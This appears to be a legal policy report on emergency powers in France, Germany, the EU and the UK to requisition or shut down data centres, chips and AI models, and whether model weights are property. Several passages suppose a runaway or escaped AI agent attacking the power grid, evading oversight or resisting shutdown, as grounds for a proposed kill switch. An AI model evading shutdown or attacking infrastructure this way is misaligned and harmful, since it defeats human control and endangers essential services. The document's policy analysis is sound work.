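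Since 2023 the French government has been able to issue priority orders, which require a defence contractor to perform its contract ahead of most other work and can shorten the delivery time. The 2026 law extends these orders to ordinary public contracts for works, supplies or services. The government could therefore order a cloud company that already sells computing to a French ministry to serve that contract first, provided the purpose is to supply the armed forces, keep their missions going or meet France's defence commitments. The company can claim compensation for direct losses. If it ignores the order, it can be fined up to twice the value of the work, capped at 5% of its average annual turnover, which would hurt a cloud company much more than the fine for defying a requisition.

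### Germany: what the Requisition Act covers

Germany's Federal Requisition Act (*Bundesleistungsgesetz*) of 1956 lets authorities demand property and services for defence, to avert an imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the state, and to meet obligations to allied forces stationed in Germany. A civilian authority normally issues the order on behalf of the army or whoever else needs the property.

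The first item listed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesleistungsgesetzes*, an amending bill from about 1960, is handing over movable property for use, for shared use or into state ownership. Servers are movable, and taking a fifth of a cluster would fit the term "shared use". An earlier draft in the Bundestag papers would have let the government take ownership only if it would use the property up or need it for a long time, and would have limited most orders for use to two years.

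Two other items in that draft could apply to computing. The first is *Werkleistungen*, work for which a company owes a finished result, such as a repair. A completed analysis of satellite images might qualify, but open-ended access to chips looks more like a lease. Germany's Federal Court of Justice classed online access to software as a lease in 2006, so an authority might do better to demand shared use of the servers. The second is an order to refrain from using property, which would let an authority make a company shut down its servers.

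The Act gives some protection to research. Under a rule extracted in Universität Trier's *BundesleistungsG*, authorities should take buildings and movable property used for charity, teaching or research only to avert or remove a danger. A university with its own cluster could rely on this rule. An AI company could try to do the same, since training a new model is research in an ordinary sense, but the protection is weakest in an actual emergency, when the authorities can cite a danger.

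### Tension, defence and a two-thirds vote

Germany's economic security acts separately let the government manage supplies, transport and labour for defence. The most relevant is the Economic Security Act (*Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz*), under which ministers can regulate how industry produces, distributes and uses goods. It was written for factories and fuel depots, and it's unclear how much of a cloud company's work it would cover. A regulation rationing new servers would have a clearer legal basis than one rationing computing time.

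These powers are mostly dormant until the conditions in the constitution are met. Germany can unlock them in four ways:

| Route | What it requires |
|---|---|
| State of defence | An armed attack on Germany, or the immediate threat of one. Two-thirds of votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of its members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments |
| State of tension | Two-thirds of votes cast in the Bundestag. The constitution doesn't define "tension", but lawyers usually take it to mean a serious risk of armed conflict |
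| Specific approval | A Bundestag vote to apply particular provisions, usually by simple majority but by two-thirds for some labour measures |
| Alliance decision | A decision by a NATO body, with the German government's agreement. A majority of Bundestag members can have the measures lifted |

The Requisition Act differs because its own purposes don't depend on a formal declaration of tension or defence, so it could be available first in a fast-moving crisis. A government taking an American company's servers would probably still want the political backing of a declaration, especially if the threat was disputed.

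A two-thirds majority might be hard to get. In the 2025 election, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won 413 of the Bundestag's 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds. If every member voted, they would need support from the far-right AfD or the Left, since the only other member, from the Danish minority party, wouldn't be enough. Specific approval for a narrow measure would be easier to get.

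A runaway AI system with no hostile state behind it wouldn't fit the state of tension as lawyers usually understand it. If the system paralysed the federal government, the Requisition Act's reference to the existence of the state would be a better basis for requisition. A pandemic would fit neither, so ministers would turn to infection law or ask the Bundestag for new legislation.

Germany's constitution requires any law that allows expropriation to set out compensation that fairly balances the interests of the public and the owner. The Constitutional Court has held that this compensation can be less than market value. During a state of defence, a federal law can set the compensation provisionally, so the owner might not know the final amount until after the war.

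Germany has modernised these laws piece by piece. It replaced its food supply acts in 2017 and moved emergency rules for telecommunications into a new telecoms act in 2021. In 2022 it amended its energy security law and used it to put Rosneft's German subsidiaries under trusteeship. A general rewrite for a digital economy would be much more work. The simplest improvement for AI would be to name computing services in the Requisition Act, so that district officials would not have to decide whether a cloud contract is a lease.

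### The European Union can change the queue

The EU has no army or police force that could occupy a data centre, and its two main supply laws work through orders and contracts. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* (2024), has applied since May 2026 and deals with unexpected crises that disrupt trade within the EU. EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU internal market emergency measures*, lists ensuring the availability of "crisis-relevant goods and services" among the act's aims.

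A company would receive a priority request only after several steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes an emergency mode.
2. The Council, where national ministers vote, activates it for up to six months.
3. A further legal act activates the particular measure and identifies what it covers. The European Union calls this "two-tier activation".
4. The Commission can ask companies for information about their capacity and stocks.
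5. It can then ask a company to put certain orders first.

The company can decline a priority request. If it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts, and the Commission can fine the company for deliberately failing to deliver.

The EU could probably designate computing as a crisis-relevant service, since the Act covers services and doesn't limit them to particular industries. That would help the Commission find out how much capacity was available. But priority requests apply only to goods. The Commission could ask a manufacturer to deliver finished servers to a hospital network first, but it couldn't use a priority request to make a cloud company run the hospitals' calculations. The Act also excludes semiconductors, because a separate law covers them.

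That law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023), or the European Chips Act. The Council can activate a crisis stage when a serious shortage of chips threatens critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The Commission can then use an "emergency toolbox" of information gathering, priority-rated orders and common purchasing. Unlike a request under the other Act, a priority-rated order can be binding, and the Commission can penalise a company that disobeys it. These orders apply to chipmakers that have obtained a special status under the Act, or that agreed that they might receive such orders in return for public money. A chipmaker can object if it lacks the capacity or if the order would be an unreasonable economic burden.

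A priority-rated order would do little for a government that needed more AI computing at short notice, because it covers chips that a factory has yet to deliver, not chips already running in a data centre. Europe also makes few of the most advanced AI chips. The buyer pays for the goods, and the Commission never acquires the factory or the stock. Both laws therefore change which customers are served first but do not authorise seizure.

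In June 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out a replacement for the Chips Act, known as Chips Act 2.0. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says it would again include information requests, priority-rated orders and joint procurement. The same package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would be a more natural place for emergency rules on computing services.

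### Taking a model off the market

The AI Act gives the Commission a different power, over general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk identified by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls such a measure a "request", but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

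This power applies directly to the American developer, wherever it runs the model, as long as the model is on the EU market, so the Commission doesn't have to find out who owns the building or the chips. However, the Commission would usually start by requesting information and evaluating the model, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. This process suits a model with a dangerous flaw much better than a cyberattack that lasts only a few days.

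Restricting a model's availability also wouldn't switch off the machines, so the developer could stop offering the model to Europeans and keep running it internally on a cluster in France. A recall order to the developer would achieve very little if the model had escaped onto other people's servers, or if it was an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The developer gets no compensation for complying.

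### Why defence requisition stays national

The EU treaties leave national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State" and do not alter national systems of property ownership. The member states have kept their armies, so they have also kept the power to requisition property for them. When the Dutch government sought control over the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, it acted under a national law, the Goods Availability Act.

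A national requisition is still subject to EU law. If France took servers from a Dutch company, the company could argue that France had restricted its freedom to do business in another member state. France would then have to justify the requisition on grounds such as public security and show that it was proportionate. An American company's subsidiary in Ireland or the Netherlands could make the same argument.

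The differences are largest when a government is in a hurry:

| Power | Speed | Reach | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| French requisition | Hours or days, by decree | People, property and services; companies based in France | Direct costs, or the normal price for a service the company usually sells |
| German Requisition Act | Days, if officials have prepared | Movable property, buildings and some services | Compensation that balances public and private interests |
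| German economic security acts | Depends on a Bundestag vote or NATO decision | Mainly the production and distribution of goods | Depends on the measure |
| EU emergency request | Probably weeks | Crisis-relevant goods, if the company agrees | The price of the order |
| Chips Act order | Probably weeks | New chips from certain manufacturers | A fair price for the order |
| AI Act restriction or recall | Probably weeks or months | Models on the EU market | None |

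For an American company choosing where to put a cluster, France appears to carry the greatest legal risk of requisition, but Germany may be less safe by comparison than it looks. Germany looks safer mainly because its law is old and its politics are divided. A French operator can read in advance who may give the order, how long a freeze lasts and how the state will calculate the compensation it owes. In Germany, some of this would depend on how a court applied a list written for lorries and warehouses to a rented share of a computer.

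## British proposals to shut down data centres in an AI emergency

Most of the powers that European governments could use on a data centre come from laws about ships, lorries, factories and fuel. In 2026, British MPs and peers proposed a power specifically for AI, which would have let a minister order a data centre to shut down if an AI system running there was causing a catastrophe.

Supporters of the shutdown power, or "kill switch", tried to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update Britain's main cybersecurity rules. The bill would set minimum cyber standards for many data centres but not all, where the law has so far set none, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. It would also let ministers give companies binding directions to protect national security. These directions have attracted less attention than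 the "kill switch", but ministers could use them to achieve much of the same effect.

### New clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, tabled the shutdown power as new clause 12. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the proposal.

The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that let a minister shut down either a whole data centre or an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

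1. There is a security or operational compromise of a computer system or network that the bill protects, such as a hospital's or an electricity company's.
2. An AI system running in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether the system acted by itself or a person was using it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to Britain's defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. A cyberattack that cut off a region's electricity for two days could meet this definition even if nobody died.

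In another respect, the trigger is too narrow. The clause covers an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped during its developer's internal tests would probably not qualify, although such an escape is one of the cases that most worry the clause's supporters.

The most useful part of the clause would require data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing any equipment they need to carry it out, keeping a secure line open to the minister, and holding regular emergency exercises. The equipment matters because a large data centre has backup generators, so cutting its grid connection doesn't reliably stop the machines. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting.

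An operator that neglected these duties would commit an offence. If a minister reasonably believed that such an offence was happening, had happened or was about to happen, officials could close the premises, turn off systems or take other action needed to control the risk. Read literally, this would let officials close a site over a missed exercise when there was no emergency. The clause doesn't expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown order, so the regulations would have had to create that offence.

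Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to vote, and the order would have no expiry date. Emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act are stricter on both points.

The High Court could confirm, change or cancel officials' actions, and could order compensation. But the clause provides this remedy only against the use of enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and not against the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed at once could therefore have a weaker claim than one that officials suspected of delaying. The clause also gives the right to apply to "the operator or provider" without defining "provider", so an American developer that rented chips in another company's building might have to argue that it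 was entitled to apply.

### What happened in Parliament

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June alongside about 20 others. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel began by pointing out that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them. In the same debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited a recent US decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. She used it to illustrate Britain's dependence on American cloud companies, but the episode also showed that an AI developer's home state can cut off British users' access to a model without taking any action against a data centre in Britain.

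MPs did not add new clause 12 to the bill. The same day, they rejected a Liberal Democrat clause on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), so the government had enough votes to control the text.

The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, the crossbencher Baroness Kidron and the Conservative Baroness Harding then proposed another version. Their amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have covered a compromise caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, which mostly fixes the problem with unreleased models. It would also have placed duties on both the owners of buildings and companies that deploy AI systems at scale. This is an improvement for co-location centres, where the operator can cut the power to a hall but may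 be unable to stop one tenant's model. Breaking the preparation rules could have led to two years in prison.

The redraft introduced new mistakes. The provision on notice and court review refers to the subsection that sets the penalties instead of the one that lets officials close premises. Government lawyers could easily have corrected this if ministers had wanted the clause.

Peers discussed the bill in September in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not hold votes and a single objection can block an amendment. They could have raised the idea again in October, but it appears not to have entered the bill. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

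Two other Lords proposals would have applied before an emergency began. One would have let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, suspend a model that failed its safety standards and posed a material risk to essential services. The other would have required the Institute's approval before some AI products could go on sale in Britain. Developers would have had to show that a product couldn't, for example, evade shutdown or copy itself.

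### The argument over a kill switch

Supporters of the clause say that ministers currently have no power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. In remarks reproduced in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argued that AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable". Lord Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

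The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because people would still develop and misuse models elsewhere. That is true of AI as a whole. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Closing every data centre in Northumberland would not stop a model in Virginia from attacking the British electricity grid.

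However, the reply doesn't address dangerous systems running in Britain, where a shutdown power could be useful even if similar systems kept running abroad. A better objection would be that using the power could disrupt other services. A single data centre may serve hospitals, banks and government departments as well as AI companies, and new clause 12 doesn't expressly require the minister to show that closing the whole building is proportionate. Human rights law would provide some of that protection, but probably only after those services had been disrupted.

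The supporters' claim is also too strong. Ministers could already use emergency regulations under Part 2 to have a cluster switched off or destroyed. They could do so before any compromise had happened, whereas new clause 12 would have applied only after one. Britain lacks any practical arrangement for using these powers on a data centre, and the clause would have required one.

### National security directions

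Clause 43 of the bill lets a minister give a company a direction if an actual or threatened compromise of its computer systems creates a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. The minister could be any Secretary of State or, under a government amendment, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who usually works from the Cabinet Office.

Companies regulated under the cybersecurity rules can receive a direction. They include operators of larger data centres, cloud companies, firms that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators have designated as critical. In August the government proposed extending this to other companies that carry out an activity essential to the economy or daily life, or that supply something needed for one. Ministers would first have to name the company, or describe its type, in regulations.

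Both Houses would normally have to approve those regulations in draft. In an urgent case, a minister could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses had approved them. Long parliamentary breaks don't count towards the 28 days. A minister could therefore bring an unregulated AI company within the power before Parliament had voted, if the company's services were important enough.

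A direction can tell a company to do something or to refrain from doing it. The listed examples include:

- changing how it manages a network or computer system
- handing over information
- restricting the use of goods, services or facilities
- removing, disabling or modifying equipment
- appointing an approved cybersecurity expert to help it comply

Under this wording, a minister could order a data centre to shut down. The minister could also require the operator to disable a group of servers, or a cloud company to suspend a customer's account. Ordering an operator to disconnect a cluster from the internet would be easier still, because that is a matter of network management and does less damage than turning everything off.

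It is much more doubtful that a direction could require a handover of equipment. A direction could require logs and technical records, and perhaps access to a model so that investigators could work out what it did. But its purpose must be to remove or reduce the risk to national security, and the list does not include taking possession of property or paying for it. British courts generally require clear words in a statute before they accept that ministers may take somebody's property. An order to give the army 2,000 chips for its own calculations would almost certainly exceed the power.

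In August the government also proposed a second type of direction, under which a minister could order a British company to stop using a particular supplier's products if using them might endanger national security. The supplier can be based anywhere and can provide its service from abroad. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) described the proposal as a response to supply-chain attacks.

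This second type partly addresses the Cabinet Office's objection, because although ministers couldn't switch off a model in Virginia, they could order British hospitals and power companies to stop using it. Such an order wouldn't stop an attacker from using the same model against them. This type is also weaker than the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the whole EU market.

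Parliament might learn little about either type of direction. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some parliamentary mechanism could examine clause 43 directions even where ministers had redacted them for security reasons, and the minister said yes. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer raised the exchange again two weeks later, so the answer evidently hadn't settled the matter. For directions about suppliers, the government offered a public notice and an annual count, with exceptions for national security. It could also order a company not to reveal that it had received a direction.

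### An attack at two in the morning

Suppose an AI agent is breaking into the electricity network's control systems, and part of the network has already failed. At 2 a.m., engineers trace the agent to a data centre in north-east England, where a customer is renting chips from an American cloud company.

Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a single minister could make emergency regulations overnight and phone a data centre's manager with an order to disconnect the chips. But the manager may never have heard of such an order, may not know which of 10,000 chips the AI agent is using, and would face at most three months in prison for refusing.

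A clause 43 direction would come with inspections and financial penalties, and could go directly to the cloud company, which can see its customers' accounts. The clause may fit the situation less well, though, because it concerns a compromise of the recipient's own systems. That would be easy to show if the agent had hacked its way onto the chips. But if a customer with a valid account was running the agent, the cloud company's systems would be working as designed, and the minister would have to argue that the customer was exploiting them without authority. A direction to the electricity company would fit the clause better, but that company can't turn off the chips.

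New clause 12 avoids this problem because its trigger covers harm to one company's systems by an AI system in another company's data centre. It would still not cover an agent that was a private tool few people in Britain could use. The peers' version would cover such an agent, and after a few exercises the operator would probably know whom to call and which cables to disconnect.

So ministers could probably stop this attack under existing law, and could do so more smoothly once the bill passes. Supporters' strongest argument for a kill switch is that a minister shouldn't have to find out during an emergency whether those powers are sufficient. The government could meet most of that concern without a kill switch by requiring data centres to rehearse a clause 43 direction.

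### The government's AI amendment

Ministers became more receptive during the autumn. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It accepted that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

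The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government aimed to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and left the details to later regulations and consultation with industry.

Smith (2026) was more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise them for refusing. If a British energy company or data centre used an American model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it.

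Smith's main worry is that developers will keep their best models out of Britain, which has no comparable models of its own. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures predate the new clause, so they can't show how many more releases it would cause developers to delay or withhold.

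Critical suppliers can receive clause 43 directions, which matter more for shutdowns than powers to inspect and test models. If Smith is right about who counts as a critical supplier, a minister could order an American developer to disable a model it was supplying to British power stations. The order would be hard to enforce if the developer had no staff or assets in Britain, though most large developers would not want to lose the British market.

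The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At this stage, the two Houses deal only with their remaining disagreements, so a general shutdown power would almost certainly need another bill. Under the current bill, data centre operators would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, which should help ministers find out whom to direct, although a fast attack could be over by then.

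### Stopping a machine and using it

A government can shut down a data centre with very little help from the owner, because someone only has to disconnect a cable or cut the power, and an official can check that it has happened. To use the machines itself, the government usually needs the owner's cooperation every day the work lasts, and a law that lets it take property or services for its own purposes.

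Examining a machine falls somewhere between shutting it down and requisitioning it for government use. Servers lose their working memory when the power goes off, and that memory may hold evidence of what an AI system was doing. New clause 12 would have let officials take "any other action necessary to control the risk", which might include keeping the machines running on an isolated network while investigators examined them. The clause would not have let a ministry run its own work on the machines afterwards.

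| Text | Could it stop a machine in Britain? | Could the government use the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | Yes, by requisitioning property or requiring services |
| New clause 12 and the peers' version | Yes, after ministers made regulations | No, except perhaps to investigate or control the danger |
| Clause 43 directions | Yes, if the recipient's systems are compromised or under threat | Only to reduce a risk to national security |
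| Directions about suppliers | Only by making a customer stop using the supplier's products | No |
| October AI amendment | Not by itself | No, though officials could inspect and test models |

In the attack on the electricity network, the government might want to stop the first cluster and use a second one to find and repair the weaknesses that the agent had exploited. A clause 43 direction could perhaps make the second cluster's owner repair its own systems. If the owner refused to rent out chips to defend everybody else's systems, ministers would have to go back to Part 2, with its 30-day limit and its votes in both Houses.

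## Whether model weights can legally be requisitioned

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act could let ministers requisition the chips, but it is much less certain that this or any other requisition law would let them take the model weights.

Requisition law developed around land, ships and lorries, which owners cannot use while the state holds them. Officials can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the developer could keep serving every customer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file. It would fit on one disk and take about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

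The developer would still have lost the secrecy of its weights, and the government couldn't reliably restore it. Officials could delete their copy, but the developer would have to trust that no others existed.

### Four routes to a model

A government could try to get the use of a model in four ways:

1. **Take the disk.** Officials requisition the hardware on which the file is stored.
2. **Take the file.** They treat the weights themselves as property, whoever owns the disk.
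3. **Take a right to use it.** The government gets legal permission to copy or run the model without the owner's consent.
4. **Order the owner to act.** The developer must supply a copy, or keep the weights and run the government's work on them.

The government needs at most a right to use an open-weight model, because it can download the file like anybody else and only the licence terms might restrict its use. If the model is secret, a right to use it is useless unless the government also obtains the file.

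### Taking the disk

A disk that stores model weights is ordinary physical property, so a valid power to requisition equipment covers it. But holding the disk doesn't give anyone the right to copy the weights, much as owning a book doesn't give anyone the right to print more copies. If the army copied the weights from a requisitioned disk to its own cluster, the developer could object that the order covered only the hardware. If the weights were encrypted, the disk might also be useless without the key.

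The Court of Appeal considered whether anyone can possess the data itself in *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014). Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. After a dispute over unpaid invoices, Your Response claimed a lien, which is a right to keep somebody's property until they pay. CMS's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that a mechanic can do this with a customer's car.

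The court held that Your Response had no lien over the database. According to Mondaq's *Intangible property*, storing information on equipment did not turn it into a physical object, so a company could control the information but not possess it. Pinsent Masons reports that the judges saw benefits in updating property law to reflect new technology but declined to make the change themselves.

The court's reasoning also implied that officials can't take a database "in execution", meaning seize it to pay a court debt. Such seizure is one of the closest everyday equivalents to requisition. A law that lets officials "take possession" of property, as Britain's wartime regulations did, would therefore be a poor fit for weights. Part 2 is less affected because it refers to the "requisition or confiscation of property" and doesn't mention possession.

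### Taking the file as property

*The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (Yang, 2025) explains that English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A lorry is a "thing in possession", while a debt is a "thing in action", a right that its owner enforces by suing. Digital assets often fit neither category.

The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* provides that a thing isn't prevented from being property "merely because" it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. In *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, the Law Commission (2025) describes a "third" category of property that could include crypto-tokens and potentially other assets. The Act doesn't place model weights in that category. It only removes one reason for excluding them. The Act doesn't extend to Scotland.

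Courts would still have to decide whether weights have the usual features of property. A 1965 House of Lords case requires a thing to be definable, identifiable by other people, capable of passing to them, and reasonably permanent. Weights easily meet these conditions. Rivalrousness is a harder test. Under the Law Commission's definition, a thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily prejudices someone else's. Weights seem to fail this test because a hundred companies could run copies of the same model at once, whereas a bitcoin passes because two people can't both spend it.

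The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026) helps both sides. Prosecutors alleged that a developer at the company behind the computer game *Old School Runescape* had taken about 705 billion virtual gold pieces, worth £543,123 in real money, from 68 players' accounts. The court held that the gold was property that could be stolen.

Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026) explains that the judges started from the words and purpose of the Theft Act and did not treat the civil law tests as decisive. A government could ask a court to read an emergency law in the same way. But the judges also distinguished the gold from knowledge, which nobody can steal because sharing it doesn't deprive the original holder of it. Copying weights also leaves the original holder with them. The government's best answer is that weights, like the gold, exist on machines, outside anybody's mind.

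The Supreme Court has refused permission to appeal, so the decision stands. *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 Act*, in Solicitors Journal, argues that English law is already in danger of extending property rights in virtual assets too far.

### What the Getty case adds

The closest English case about an AI model is the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a photo agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. Under copyright law, an infringing copy must be an "article", which suggests a physical object.

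The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, according to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). But Getty lost on this point because the model didn't contain or store copies of its pictures. The ruling shows that a court will sometimes read an old legal term broadly enough to cover a model. It doesn't show that a model is property, because the judge was interpreting a different term in a different law.

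The ruling also helps a government that wants to copy weights. If a model contained copies of photographs, copying the model would copy those too, and the photographers might sue. That protection could disappear, because Getty has permission to appeal and argues that an "infringing copy" needn't contain an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a government taking a model trained abroad might need regulations to protect itself from photographers' claims.

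### Taking a right to use the model

Patent law already has a similar route. Under section 55 of the *Patents Act 1977*, a government department, or a company it authorises, can use a patented invention in the United Kingdom "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent. The department and the owner agree terms before or after the use, and a court sets the terms if they can't agree.

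Section 59 widens the permitted purposes during a declared emergency to include fighting a war, maintaining essential supplies and services, and ensuring that the community's "whole resources" serve its interests. A pandemic or an AI emergency could also qualify. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order declaring the emergency period before it begins, so this would be slower than making emergency regulations. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted during the Covid-19 pandemic that no government had ever declared such a period.

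Crown use wouldn't give the government access to a secret model. A patent might cover a method of training a model or running it faster, but not the particular weights that training produced. Patent owners also have to publish how their inventions work, so the government usually needs only legal permission to use them, but it can't use secret weights without a copy of the file.

Section 57 comes closer, because it overrides licence terms that restrict the use of "any model, document or information" relating to the invention. "Model" here almost certainly means a physical model, though "information" might cover weights if they were closely enough connected to a patented method. But the section doesn't authorise anyone to disclose information in breach of an agreement, so a department could use information it already had but couldn't make the developer hand over more.

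Copyright law has no general equivalent to Crown use. It is also doubtful whether copyright protects weights, because training software, rather than a person, sets the numbers. Trade secret law also gives the government no general right to use a company's secrets.

Parliament made a narrow exception for defence production in 1958. A minister can free a manufacturer from agreements or copyright restrictions that limit its use of technical information it already has. Suppose a British drone maker holds a copy of an American model under a licence that bans military use. The minister could perhaps lift the ban, if the weights counted as part of the drone's design. The manufacturer would normally have to spend at least three months trying to negotiate first, unless it reported sooner that agreement was unlikely. The power doesn't authorise disclosure, so it wouldn't help a drone maker that could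 use the model only over the internet.

### Does "property" in an emergency law include weights?

A government lawyer would begin with the wording of section 22 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which refers to "property" without adding "physical" or "movable". The section's purpose is to let ministers respond to emergencies that Parliament couldn't predict. The 2025 Act answers the objection that weights fit neither of the old categories. Copying also harms a developer, since much of the value of secret weights comes from nobody else having them.

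The developer's best reply is that requisition means taking something temporarily and then returning it, whereas copying a file takes nothing that the government could return. Section 22 also lacks the Theft Act's express reference to "other intangible property", and courts are reluctant to read a vague power as permission to take private property.

I think the developer has the better argument about copying. But if officials deleted every copy of a dangerous model, the developer would lose it as completely as it would lose a lorry they burned. A court might therefore find it easier to treat weights as property when the government destroys them than when it copies them.

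Even if the developer won the argument about "property", it could still lose the case, because ministers could instead use their power to make a company perform a function, such as supplying a copy of the model. Regulations could also disapply copyright legislation, and should be broad enough to override contracts and duties of confidence. Ministers would still have to show that these measures were necessary and proportionate.

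The royal prerogative offers no such alternative. Its main precedents concern physical property, and using it to make a company hand over a secret file would extend it considerably.

| Legal step | Position in English law |
|---|---|
| A power to requisition equipment covers the disk | Settled |
| Nobody can possess a file in the way they possess a disk | Settled by the Court of Appeal, though the Supreme Court could disagree |
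| A digital thing can be property without fitting either of the old categories | Settled by the 2025 Act, except in Scotland |
| Weights have the features of property | Untested, with rivalrousness the main doubt |
| "Property" in section 22 includes weights | Untested |
| Emergency regulations can make a developer supply or run a model | Untested, but the wording appears wide enough |

Arguing that weights aren't property is risky for developers, because they may want to argue the opposite when they claim compensation. The argument could also help a government that has a power to demand information. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, ministers could direct some companies to hand over information to reduce a risk to national security. This power would be much more useful to investigators examining a dangerous model than to a health ministry that wanted to use one.

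Requisition laws that cover services or rights could give a government use of a model, but they don't clearly require anyone to hand over the weights. Norway's 1950 act covers "movables", which fits weights poorly, but Norway's Civil Protection Act adds "rights", and the Swedish and French laws cover services. A right could include a customer's licence to use a model, and a service could include running it. A new law could settle whether weights must be handed over by expressly covering "software and data, including by supplying a copy".

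### Two orders for the same model

Suppose Britain is at war and the army wants an American developer's model to analyse intercepted messages. The model runs on 400 servers, each with eight chips, in hall 3 of a British data centre. A hospital group has another 30 servers in the same hall. The developer keeps its stored copy of the weights in hall 5.

Ministers could make emergency regulations requisitioning "all equipment in hall 3". Officials could carry out the order the same day, and the army would get 3,200 chips, along with the hospital group's servers, which it doesn't want. If soldiers unplugged the machines to move them, the copy of the weights in working memory would be lost, and the order wouldn't cover the stored copy in hall 5. Even if the weights were on a disk in hall 3, the order wouldn't make clear whether the army could copy them or had to delete its copies when it returned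 the disk.

An order to "provide a working copy of the model" covers what the army wants, but not the chips needed to run it. It also has to go to someone who can obey it. The data centre operator probably can't read the weights, and the developer's British subsidiary may not have permission to copy them. The parent company in California may have both the weights and the authority to copy them, but it would be hard for British prosecutors to reach.

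The order should also define "working", because weights are of little use without the software that loads them and details of the model's architecture. A careful order would name the version, require the developer to supply all of this in readable form, and set a test, such as matching the original's answers to 200 questions with random variation switched off. It should also specify who may use the copy, for what purpose, and when the army must delete it.

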